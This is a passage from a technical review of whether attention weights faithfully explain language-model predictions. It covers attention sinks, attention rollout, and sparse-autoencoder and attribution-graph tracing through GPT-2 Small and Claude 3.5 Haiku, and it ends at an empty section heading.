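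The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new BiLSTMs to match the original's outputs while moving their attention as far from the original's as possible. These models reached average divergences of 0.4 to 0.5 with F1 scores close to the original's. This showed, as the earlier work had not, that models with different attention can make nearly the same predictions, although attention can move considerably less freely than the text-by-text search had suggested. The small network also did poorly when guided by the adversarial weights, except on anaemia, where a few strongly predictive words probably made the useful weights hard to avoid.

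### Plausible and faithful explanations

The two papers differ partly over what an explanation has to do. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the now standard definitions, in which an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible whether or not the model used the word. The paper warns that an explanation with legal consequences may do the most harm when it is plausible but unfaithful.

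Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides an explanation, though not the only possible one. They consider this enough for work that seeks plausible rationales, but agree that the adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single faithful account.

Faithfulness is also hard to test. The obvious method is to remove a component that is important according to the explanation and see whether the output changes, but redundancy can make important components look unimportant (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

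### From one attention layer to many heads

The problem of interchangeable weights carries over to transformers, where different weights in a single head can produce exactly the same output. If there are 200 key positions and each value vector has 64 numbers, the value vectors must be linearly dependent, and there are at least 135 independent ways to shift small amounts of weight between positions without changing the head's output. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend attention as an explanation by isolating the effective components of the attention matrix. They report that these components have a causal role in tasks that depend on context, and they argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect.

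Transformers also have many heads in each layer, so there is no single heatmap. To account for the value vectors as well as the weights, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of the vector that a head adds for each key position, $\|A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j\|$, including any bias in the value step.

They applied this to BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole passage at once. Its heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that token's vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so the two factors largely cancel for separators. Common words also contribute less than rare ones because their vectors are shorter, not because heads attend to them less.

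In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues used attention to match each English word to its German source. In the best layer, the error rate against reference alignments was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths. This result is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it measures agreement with a reference alignment, not what the model relied on.

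Scoring vectors by length also ignores their direction. If a head adds two equally long vectors, one that raises the "singular verb comes next" feature and one that lowers it, both get the same score.

### Attention sinks

In current models, the first token usually serves as the default position, much as the separator does in BERT. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured attention from the last token of texts 4,096 tokens long. In all but the two bottom layers, the first token often received more than half of that attention. A token that attracts this much attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink.

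*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that attention sinks arise because a head's weights have to sum to 1 even when the head needs little from the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks help the model by keeping information at different positions from mixing too much.

The sink's key vector is also unusually short, which by itself would tend to lower its attention scores. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes the small value vector, which lets the head add almost nothing, from the match between query and key, which determines when the head does so.

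*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the value vectors in five Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The sink's value vector was typically 5 to 30 per cent as long as the median value vector in the same head. If it is 10 per cent as long, an attention weight of 0.6 on the sink adds no more to the head's output than a weight of 0.06 on a token with a median-length vector. Consistent with this, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time and found that removing those with the most attention on the first token had the least effect on scores in a multiple-choice knowledge test.

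Ignoring sinks automatically would still be a mistake. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. The strength of sinks also depends on the model's design. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks grow stronger when a model has fewer, larger heads, and earlier work had shown that gated attention, in which a head's output can be scaled down directly, reduces them.

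Even a sink with a tiny value vector affects the model through the softmax. If the sink holds 0.6 of the weight, removing it multiplies every other weight in the head by 2.5. This is why deleting the first tokens from a long text badly damages a model's predictions, as *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports.

### Following attention through the layers

Attention weights in a late layer refer to positions in the layer below, whose vectors already mix information from many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over all heads in a layer and then mixes the result equally with the identity matrix, to represent the residual connection:

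$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives a score for each input word. Suppose "that" puts 0.8 of its attention on "athlete" in layer 1, and "like" puts 0.6 on "that" in layer 2. Halving these weights gives 0.4 and 0.3, so this path contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the score of "athlete" at "like". Rollout adds up the contributions of all such paths. A variant, attention flow, treats the halved weights as the capacities of pipes, so this path could carry 0.3, the smaller of the two.

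Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and ranked the words by the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. In the first layer, where little mixing has happened, raw attention did better, at 0.69 against 0.32 for both rollout and flow. On DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the gain nearly vanished, with last-layer correlations with gradients of 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They warned that in models that mask later words, as current language models do, rollout and flow are biased towards early tokens unless one corrects for it.

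Rollout treats attention weight as the share of information that moves, so it leaves out the OV circuits and the MLP layers. It is still used: *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to a transformer that predicts a number from a set of input variables, and states that its results describe movement under the rollout approximation rather than the exact changes in the model's hidden states.

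### Tests in more recent models

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, compared attention weights with the effects of interventions in models that answer questions about a supplied text. They hid random halves of the text from the attention heads and measured how much less probable the original answer became. Attention averaged over all heads predicted these effects poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model.

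They then learned one coefficient for each head, using 2,000 examples with 32 interventions each, and scored new texts by the weighted sum of the heads' attention. This worked about as well as running many interventions on every new text. Since the attention weights themselves didn't change, much of the problem with averaging them must come from treating all heads alike. In a question about the length of a player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances that appear in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. A coefficient reflects how useful a head is on average, so it doesn't show what the head moved in a particular text.

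Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which raised the average weight on these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. They found no significant benefit in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, the change helped at short distances and hurt at long ones. It may have harmed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but that result is based on only two random seeds. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back. Changing every head by the same amount is also open to the 2019 objection that a model may not be able to use weights it was never trained with.

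Their other argument is less convincing. OPT-1.3B recalled facts from 80 tokens back 84 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Dangal and Shakya take this as evidence that the decline of attention with distance doesn't determine recall. But attention declined faster in the Llama model, so the result also fits the view that it does.

A related mismatch appears in a design that applies attention to the outputs of earlier layers instead of to earlier words. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), the MLP layers gave the original token vectors less than half as much weight as they gave the current block's output. But removing the token vectors lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current block's output.

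### Consequences for feature links

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients. A feature link is closer to those gradients than to attention weights. For a transcoder feature, the link equals the source's activation times the gradient of the target's pre-activation with respect to that activation, with attention held fixed. The weak correlation is therefore a reason to prefer feature links to raw attention weights, although gradients also have limits.

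The OV term addresses the objection that attention weights don't reflect content. It includes the size of the value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues' method does, so most links from sinks come out small. It also accounts for the vector's direction, which its length doesn't capture. The SAE makes the mixing of positions less of a problem. If an earlier head has already copied the singular number from "athlete" to "that", an SAE can show it as a feature at "that", and a further link can trace it back to "athlete".

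Interchangeable weights remain a problem. Suppose "athlete" and "that" both carry the same "singular noun" feature at equal strength, and a head gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.3. Swapping the weights would swap the strengths of the two links without changing the feature's total contribution. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies to these links, which describe the weights the model computed even if others would have worked as well. But explaining why the model computed those weights still requires the QK attribution. The OV term also doesn't capture competition in the softmax, so an attention sink can have almost no link to a feature while weakening every other link through the same head.

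Labels can also make a link seem plausible before anyone has tested it. A link from "singular noun" to "singular verb comes next", for example, looks right to anyone who knows English grammar. Controls similar to those from 2019 could help here. One could retrain the SAEs from several random seeds to see whether the link reappears, or compare its strength with that of links from unrelated features that are equally active. Testing faithfulness would require changing the source feature in the real model and letting the attention patterns change as a result.

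## GPT-2 Small: tracing features back through fixed attention

GPT-2 Small is an open model from 2019 with about 100 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each, few enough for researchers to inspect every head. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made one of the first thorough attempts to trace features back through attention in this model. For some findings, they also changed the model's internal activity and measured the effect, which is necessary to test faithfulness.

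### An SAE on the heads' combined output

Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE takes as input the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads, before the output matrix $W_O$, as do the attention SAEs in *Gemma Scope*. Each head contributes 64 numbers, so the input vector has 768. A separate SAE for each head would have split up any feature that several heads produce together. An SAE trained on the layer's final output should find the same features, but by then $W_O$ has mixed the heads' contributions.

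A feature's decoder direction $d$ has the same 12 segments as the joined vector. Weight-based head attribution gives head $k$ a share of the feature according to the length of its segment:

$$h_k = \frac{\|d_k\|}{\sum_{m=1}^{12} \|d_m\|}$$

If only two segments are nonzero, with lengths of 0.8 and 0.6, the two heads get shares of 0.57 and 0.43. This calculation uses no text, so it indicates which heads usually write the feature rather than which ones wrote it in a particular sentence.

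An average of 3 to 21 SAE features were active on each token, depending on the layer. To measure reconstruction, Kissane and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's and checked how much worse the model predicted text, compared with setting the output to zero. The SAEs recovered between 76 per cent (layer 8) and 99 per cent (layer 0) of the performance lost by zeroing. They acknowledge that zeroing may be too harsh a baseline, which would inflate these percentages. They also examined 30 random features from each layer, excluding those that almost never activate, and found a clear pattern in 60 to 97 per cent of them, with an average of 80 per cent across layers. Because the samples are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for layer 8, which had the lowest share, runs from 41 to 77 per cent. In one layer of the larger Gemma 2B, an SAE with an average of 90 active features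 recovered 75 per cent of the loss, and 66 per cent of the sampled features were interpretable.

### Splitting an activation by word and by feature

To find out where an activation came from on a particular text, Kissane and colleagues introduced direct feature attribution. A feature's pre-activation at position $i$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $w$ with the joined vector, plus a constant. The encoder vector also has one segment per head, and each head's output is a sum over key positions. Leaving out constant biases, the pre-activation is

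$$p_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, w_h^\top W^h_V\, \frac{x_j}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the divisor that the normalisation step applied at position $j$. Adding up the terms for one head gives that head's contribution. Adding up the terms for one key position, over all heads, gives the contribution of that word.

A second SAE, trained on the residual stream, then divides $x_j$ into features. A source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $d_s$ contributes

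$$a_s \sum_h \frac{A^h_{ij}}{n_j}\, w_h^\top W^h_V\, d_s$$

This is the link formula with an encoder vector as the target direction. It omits the output matrix because the target SAE takes the heads' outputs as input before that matrix is applied. For the residual stream, Kissane and colleagues used SAEs released by Joseph Bloom, which have 24,576 features per layer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still describes these SAEs as the reference set for this model.

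The contributions of all features, error terms and biases add up exactly to the pre-activation, because the split uses the attention weights that the model computed on that text. Fixed attention becomes an assumption only when someone uses a contribution to predict what would happen without its source.

The recursive form repeats the calculation at earlier layers. The residual stream at the key position is a sum of earlier layers' outputs, so the source feature's pre-activation also splits into contributions from those layers. If a large contribution comes from an attention layer, that layer's SAE divides it into features, and any of these can become the next target. If it comes from an MLP layer, the trace stops, because the method has no linear formula for what the MLP layer did.

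A short trace starts from a layer 3 feature active on "She" in "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". The word-by-word split leads back to "anda", the second token of "Amanda". The main sources there include a feature for names ending in "anda" and one for "Amanda" itself.

### From "Dave" to "isn't" by way of "is"

GPT-2 Small tends to continue sentences like "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" with "he". At the last token, the most active attention feature in layer 10 is number 14709, which makes words such as "he" and "his" more likely. Kissane and colleagues report these contributions to it from each position:

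| Start marker | So | Dave | is | a | really | good | friend | isn | 't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The token "is" contributes the most, nearly five times as much as "Dave". The start-of-text marker, a typical attention sink, lowers the feature by 0.27, so a sink's contribution isn't always negligible.

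Part of the 0.52 comes from feature 8758, which is active on words that follow a name, so these numbers alone don't show that the verb settled the pronoun. Feature 8758 supplies 0.06, the error term supplies 0.13, and a feature for certain uses of "is" supplies 0.07. The three largest contributions to feature 8758, measured on its own scale, come from the MLP layer in layer 5 (3.14) and the attention layers in layers 2 and 3 (2.61 and 2.21). In layer 2, the leading attention feature is for words that follow "Dave", and the texts that activate it most include "Dave Grohl" and "Dave Chappelle". Its decoder weights are spread over several heads, none with a share above 0.18.

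Early attention heads therefore copied information about "Dave" to "is", and layer 10 collected some of it from there. A head can attend to one word and retrieve information about another.

This trace explains only a small part of the prediction. Feature 8758 supplies about a ninth of the contribution from "is", less than half as much as the unlabelled error term. It is active after names in general, so the link doesn't show how the model distinguished "he" from "she". The largest contribution to feature 8758 came from an MLP layer, where the trace had to stop.

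Independent experiments support the route through "is". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an automated search on 100 sentences of this type, which Mathwin and colleagues had used to study pronouns. The search tests each connection between parts of the model by replacing what it carries with activity from a sentence such as "That person is a really great friend, isn't". It keeps only the connections whose replacement changes the output enough. In the route it keeps, heads in layers 4 and 6 bring information from the name to "is", the MLP layer in layer 7 processes it there, and two heads in layers 9 and 10 carry the result to the end. Mathwin and colleagues confirmed that these last two heads attend to "is", and further patching supported the view that this path is important.

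These experiments didn't test the "Dave" feature. The route found in them uses heads in different layers from the feature trace and includes an MLP layer that the trace couldn't have crossed. The experiments are good evidence that the information passes through "is", but not that the feature from layer 2 contributes much to this.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues examined a feature that is active on a repeated token if "board" followed its earlier occurrence, as when "black" appears again after "blackboard".

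Over 10 million tokens, one induction head explained 94 per cent of the variance in this feature. When the feature's activation was above 5, earlier "board" tokens explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance across key positions. Removing the feature worsened the model's predictions, and 82 per cent of the effect occurred where "board" was the correct next token, which agrees with the attribution. Other features depend on several heads. For one that is active in questions starting with "Which", three heads each explained more than 10 per cent of the variance.

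Weight-based attribution also predicted the behaviour of features well. In the same two-layer model, 586 features had at least 60 per cent of their weight in the induction head, and 450 of them passed a behavioural test for induction. Only 3 of 500 features with little weight in that head passed.

Kissane and colleagues then read the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related, so they estimate that about 90 per cent of heads have more than one role. Even those 14 may have other roles, since ten features can't capture everything a head does. As a check without SAEs, they removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses. Removing head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10, counting from 0) reduced performance the most on both.

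The survey also suggested why layer 5 has two induction heads that had seemed redundant. Most of the top features for head 5.1 required at least two matching tokens, as when "A B" reappears after an earlier "A B C", while head 5.5 also responded to a single match. On random repeated sequences, head 5.1's average attention weight on the token to be copied rose from below 0.3 for one matching token to above 0.7 for longer matches. Head 5.5 already averaged about 0.7 with one. Kissane and colleagues then changed a word in real texts with longer matches so that only one matching token remained. Head 5.1's average weight fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

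### Finding the indirect object

In the indirect object task, GPT-2 Small is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues had previously traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. By their account, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the final "to", where it makes later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy the name. The information from the second "John" also includes a signal that helps locate the first "John", but Wang and colleagues didn't determine what that signal was.

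To identify this signal, Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 attention features one at a time at the second "John" and measured the gap between the model's logits for "Mary" and "John". Hundreds of features were active there at least once, but only three reduced the gap by more than 0.2 on average when removed. Two of them respond to repeated words that earlier came right before "and", and the third responds to repeated words that came right after it. All three come mainly from head 5.5, whose attention pattern would look like ordinary induction in either case. The features suggest that the signal is which side of "and" the repeated name was on, rather than its position in the sentence.

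They tested this without SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 with those from a text that had different names and extra words but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of the gap, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0 per cent. When the replacement text differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43 per cent. With five other substitutes for "and", it kept between 29 per cent ("including") and 68 per cent ("plus"). The signal may therefore concern joined names more generally, with "and" as the usual case. A related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or".

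These experiments let the later attention patterns change, so they are much stronger evidence than the "Dave" trace, which didn't involve altering any features.

Kissane and colleagues also examined a name mover's attention score for the name after "and", focusing on the part that depends on layer 5 features reaching the final "to" through head 8.6. Across 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62 per cent of the variance in the contributions to this part of the score, while pairs involving an error term explained about 15 per cent. The eight pairs raise the score of the correct answer when "Mary" comes after "and", as in the example, and lower the score of the wrong answer when "John" does. Wang and colleagues had described head 8.6 as suppressing attention to the repeated name, but when "Mary" comes after "and", the head also promotes attention to "Mary".

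They couldn't trace the whole task from input to output because substituting SAE reconstructions in layer 0 and layers 7 to 11, where the name movers are, distorted the model's predictions. Substituting them in layers 1 to 6 left its performance almost unchanged.

### Traces through MLP layers and attention scores

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied the same model and filled two of these gaps. They replaced its MLP layers with transcoders, so a trace could continue through them, and they analyzed attention scores as a regular second step. They first traced an output back through OV circuits and transcoders with attention fixed. They then chose the heads that mattered, split those heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, and traced these features back in the same way.

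The resulting graphs are large, so Ge and colleagues remove weak features automatically. Their method discards a feature as soon as its contribution proves too small in the backward calculation, so influence that passed through it doesn't count toward the contributions of earlier features. The usual approach calculates every feature's contribution before discarding the small ones. On 20 indirect object prompts, graphs pruned with the new method consistently accounted for more of the output than conventionally pruned graphs of the same size.

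One example shows the difference between the information a head carries and the reason it attends. In "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", the model has to predict "M" after the second "Web". Head 5.1 attends to the first "M", where a single "M" feature supplies 35 per cent of the activation of the feature that predicts "M", and seven related features supply another 33 per cent. But the feature pairs that contribute most to the attention score match a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a "preceded by Web" feature at the first "M". A head in layer 2 wrote the "preceded by Web" feature by copying information from the previous token. This feature is at the same position as the "M" features, but a trace through the OV circuit alone would find only the "M" features. The text repeats "in" as well as "Web", which fits head 5.1's tendency to attend to longer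 matches.

In another example, Ge and colleagues traced a layer 1 feature that is active inside square brackets, using the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At "3", just after the inner bracket closes, features for opening brackets contribute 314 per cent of its activation, and a feature for closing brackets cancels most of the excess. Both effects pass mostly through one head, which attends to brackets whatever the current token is. The head's attention score comes mainly from a constant bias matching the bracket features, so no feature at the current token explains it.

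On the indirect object task, Ge and colleagues recovered the same types of heads as Wang and colleagues, but found that the key features depend on the order of the names. When "Mary" comes second, the name movers rely on a feature for the second of two things joined by "and". When "Mary" comes first, they rely on a feature for a person or object likely to be the main topic. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous, but experiments by Kissane and colleagues support the part about "and".

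To evaluate a graph, Ge and colleagues add up the contributions of its token and position inputs and compare the total with the model's actual output. They consider it an advantage that this requires no intervention, because redundancy can distort the effects of removing a component. But the calculation shows only how much of the output the retained paths add up to, not whether the model would behave differently without them. They also discard all error terms, although their attention SAEs explained only 69 to 92 per cent of the variance, depending on the layer, and their transcoders 73 to 94 per cent.

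The score analysis by Ge and colleagues recovers some of the features that a trace with fixed attention misses, but it doesn't calculate how attention would shift without those features. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the QK circuits largely unexplained, and on the indirect object task they remove only a few features in one kind of sentence. Neither paper reports removing the "Dave" feature to see whether the pronoun changes, or the "preceded by Web" feature to see whether head 5.1 stops attending to "M".

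## Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt Sally"

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used this prompt to show where their method, the attribution graph, fails. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the method to explain what the graph had missed.

### How an attribution graph works

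An attribution graph is a map, for one prompt, of the features that led to an output and the links between them. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues substitute a cross-layer transcoder for the model's MLP layers. The largest one they trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. The graph has four kinds of node:

- a feature that is active at one position
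- the original vector of one token
- an error term, the part of an MLP layer's output at one position that the transcoder misses
- a likely next token, represented by its logit (the score that the model converts into a probability)

Links run from features, token vectors and error terms to later features and to the output. The strength of a link from source $s$ to target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

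where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The coefficient $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector through attention heads and residual connections. With attention and normalisation fixed, these routes are linear. Routes that pass through another feature don't count towards $w$, since they appear in the graph as chains of links.

If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the "Aunt Sally" prompt has 14 tokens and about 3,300 active features. Even for prompts this short, the number of links can run into the millions, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every link and rescale the links into each node so that they sum to 1. Multiplying the rescaled links along a path gives the strength of that path. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths that connect them. Suppose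 a "say Sally" feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the output node, and a "Sally" feature supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Sally". This path then adds 0.2 to the influence of the "Sally" feature. With the rescaled links in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after a finite number of terms because links only go from earlier layers to later ones. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it multiplies links between features instead of attention weights.

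Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the links responsible for roughly 98 per cent of what is left. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of links about 500-fold. For one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87.

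The method works well when the main question is which pieces of information the model combined. For instance, the 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Its graph has one path from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, and another from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either path, the logit for "basketball" fell sharply, but the features on the other path changed much less. This supports the idea that the two paths are parallel, as the graph shows.

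### What the graph misses

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph links "Sally" features at the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features at the final "Aunt", and also directly to the output. This is accurate, because attention heads did carry the name forward, but the graph doesn't show why they attended to "Sally". They might have done so because it is the only name in the text, because it followed "Aunt" the last time, or because of its position. These explanations could lead to different predictions on a text that also mentions Uncle Bob.

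Elhage and colleagues could already explain this kind of repetition from their work on small models without MLP layers. An induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before "Sally" matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph might count as a step backward in this case.

The graph adds together the contributions of all the heads behind each link, so it doesn't show which heads carried it. It also takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why those heads attended where they did. Head loadings can identify the heads, and QK attributions can explain their attention scores. Ge and colleagues had already combined QK attributions with a transcoder graph in GPT-2 Small, but they relied on earlier manual work to know which heads to examine. Nobody had done that work for Haiku, so Kamath and colleagues had to compute head loadings for every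 link.

### Counting paths through the heads

Head loadings are easy to compute when two features are one layer apart. In a transcoder graph, however, a single link can span many layers. At each layer, the information can pass through any one of $H$ heads or stay on the residual connection, which gives $H + 1$ options. Over $L$ layers, the number of paths is up to

$$(H+1)^L$$

With two layers of one head each, there are four paths: through neither head, only the earlier one, only the later one, or both. With 5 layers of 12 heads each, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ paths. These counts include only the choice of heads, but a chain of two heads can also go through different intermediate words, as when one head copies the singular number from "athlete" to "that" and a later head copies it from "that" to "like".

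Computing the total over all these paths takes little compute, because a backward pass through the model combines the options at each layer before moving to the next, but dividing the total among the paths takes a lot, because each path needs its own product of matrices. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this, since their features can still be many layers apart. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might find the important paths without listing them all, but they avoided the problem by placing features at every layer. Each link then crosses a single attention layer, so it has one head loading per head. In the example with 12 heads and 5 layers, a chain of five links has 60 head loadings.

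### Where to place the features

Kamath and colleagues tried three designs. The first replaces each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features moves between positions through its own weighted combination of heads. The second, which Ge and colleagues also used, combines SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer with transcoders for the MLP layers. They adopted the third, which has an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and links features in adjacent layers.

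They rejected the multi-token transcoders and the attention-output SAEs because errors accumulated in the residual stream across layers until error terms dominated the links. The stream is a sum of all the earlier layers' outputs. If a separate dictionary approximates each output, a feature in layer 10 can receive unlabelled input from the errors of every layer below it. A residual-stream SAE instead approximates the whole sum directly at each layer.

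This need not conflict with the finding in *Gemma Scope* that SAE reconstructions did more harm in the residual stream than at the output of an attention or MLP layer, because that test replaced the model's activity at one place at a time. Kamath and colleagues needed to describe every layer at once, and small errors at many places can add up to more than a larger error at one place.

Without transcoders, links through MLP layers are no longer linear and have to be approximated with gradients. Kamath and colleagues warn that the resulting links may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the particular prompt.

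Adding features at every layer can also lengthen a graph's paths. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On a similar prompt, the separate transcoders produced a path of length 7 consisting entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. Residual-stream SAEs are likely to cause similar repetition, because a feature that persists through many layers needs a node in each. But having features at every layer makes it possible to assign every step between positions to particular heads.

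The analysis of a prompt then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model and use the SAEs to divide the residual stream at every layer and position into features.
2. Compute the links between features in adjacent layers and prune the graph.
3. For each important link between two positions, calculate the head loadings and select the heads with the largest ones.
4. Expand those heads' attention scores for the two positions into pairs of features, and sort the pairs by size.
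5. Change one of these features inside the selected heads' QK circuits, and check whether attention and the model's answer change.

### How "Sally" gets its label

For the model to find "Sally" again by way of "Aunt", it has to record at the position of "Sally" that this is an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues therefore looked at all the links in the pruned graph from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most of the many links connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. Nearly all the strong links ran through the same few heads.

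The attention scores of these heads came mostly from query-side features for first names, at "Sally", paired with key-side features for titles that come before names, at "Aunt". The title features are also active on words like "Mr.". The heads therefore used general features to match a name with its title, and then carried more specific information about which title it was.

In the usual account of induction, a "previous token" head first copies information from each word to the next. Kamath and colleagues use the same term for the heads here, although their analysis explains the attention by the words' content instead of their order. Content alone would not always be enough. In "Mr. Brown visited Aunt Sally", both "Mr." and "Aunt" are titles, and "Sally" should get its label from "Aunt", the nearer one. Kamath and colleagues expect position to matter in such cases but left it out of this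 analysis.

### How the final "Aunt" finds "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues next traced the links into the "Sally" output and the "say Sally" features at the final "Aunt". As in the original graph, the links came from "Sally" features at the word "Sally". A small set of heads carried them, and the QK attributions suggest that these heads combined two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

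Earlier heads mark "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt", and later heads attend to "Sally" because of that mark. The first "Aunt" therefore affects the answer through the later heads' keys. A graph with fixed attention can't show this route, because the only effect is on where the later heads attend.

The match is also looser than in the usual account. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the strongest pairs in a head that copies repeated text would match "current token is X" with "token after X". In Haiku, the pairs that Kamath and colleagues emphasise involve a whole category of names. A feature for the names of aunts and uncles would not distinguish Aunt Sally from Uncle Bob, so completing a text with both would require some further match.

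### Two independent matches for "Mary Sue"

In a variant of the prompt, a more specific match works alongside the general one. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles on the query side match the same kind of feature on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little.

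Suppose the "Mary" match adds 2 to the attention score and the aunt-or-uncle match adds 3. The contributions would then look like this:

| Query-side feature | Key side: token after "Mary" | Key side: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 |

If the head made only one comparison, each entry would be the product of a number for the query-side feature and a number for the key-side feature. The two diagonals would then have equal products, so the cross terms would also multiply to 6 and couldn't both be close to zero. Since they are both close to zero, the table has a rank of at least 2, which means the head makes at least two separate comparisons.

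The two contributions add in the score, but the softmax exponentiates scores, so their effects on the attention weight multiply. A contribution of 2 multiplies the weight on "Sue" by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to any word whose score stays the same. A contribution of 3 multiplies it by about 20, and both together by about 148. A word that passes both comparisons can therefore receive far more attention than words that pass only one.

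Kamath and colleagues stress that this is still a drastic simplification. Other pairs also contributed, including those that matched the query-side bias with general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current word.

### Changing where the heads attend

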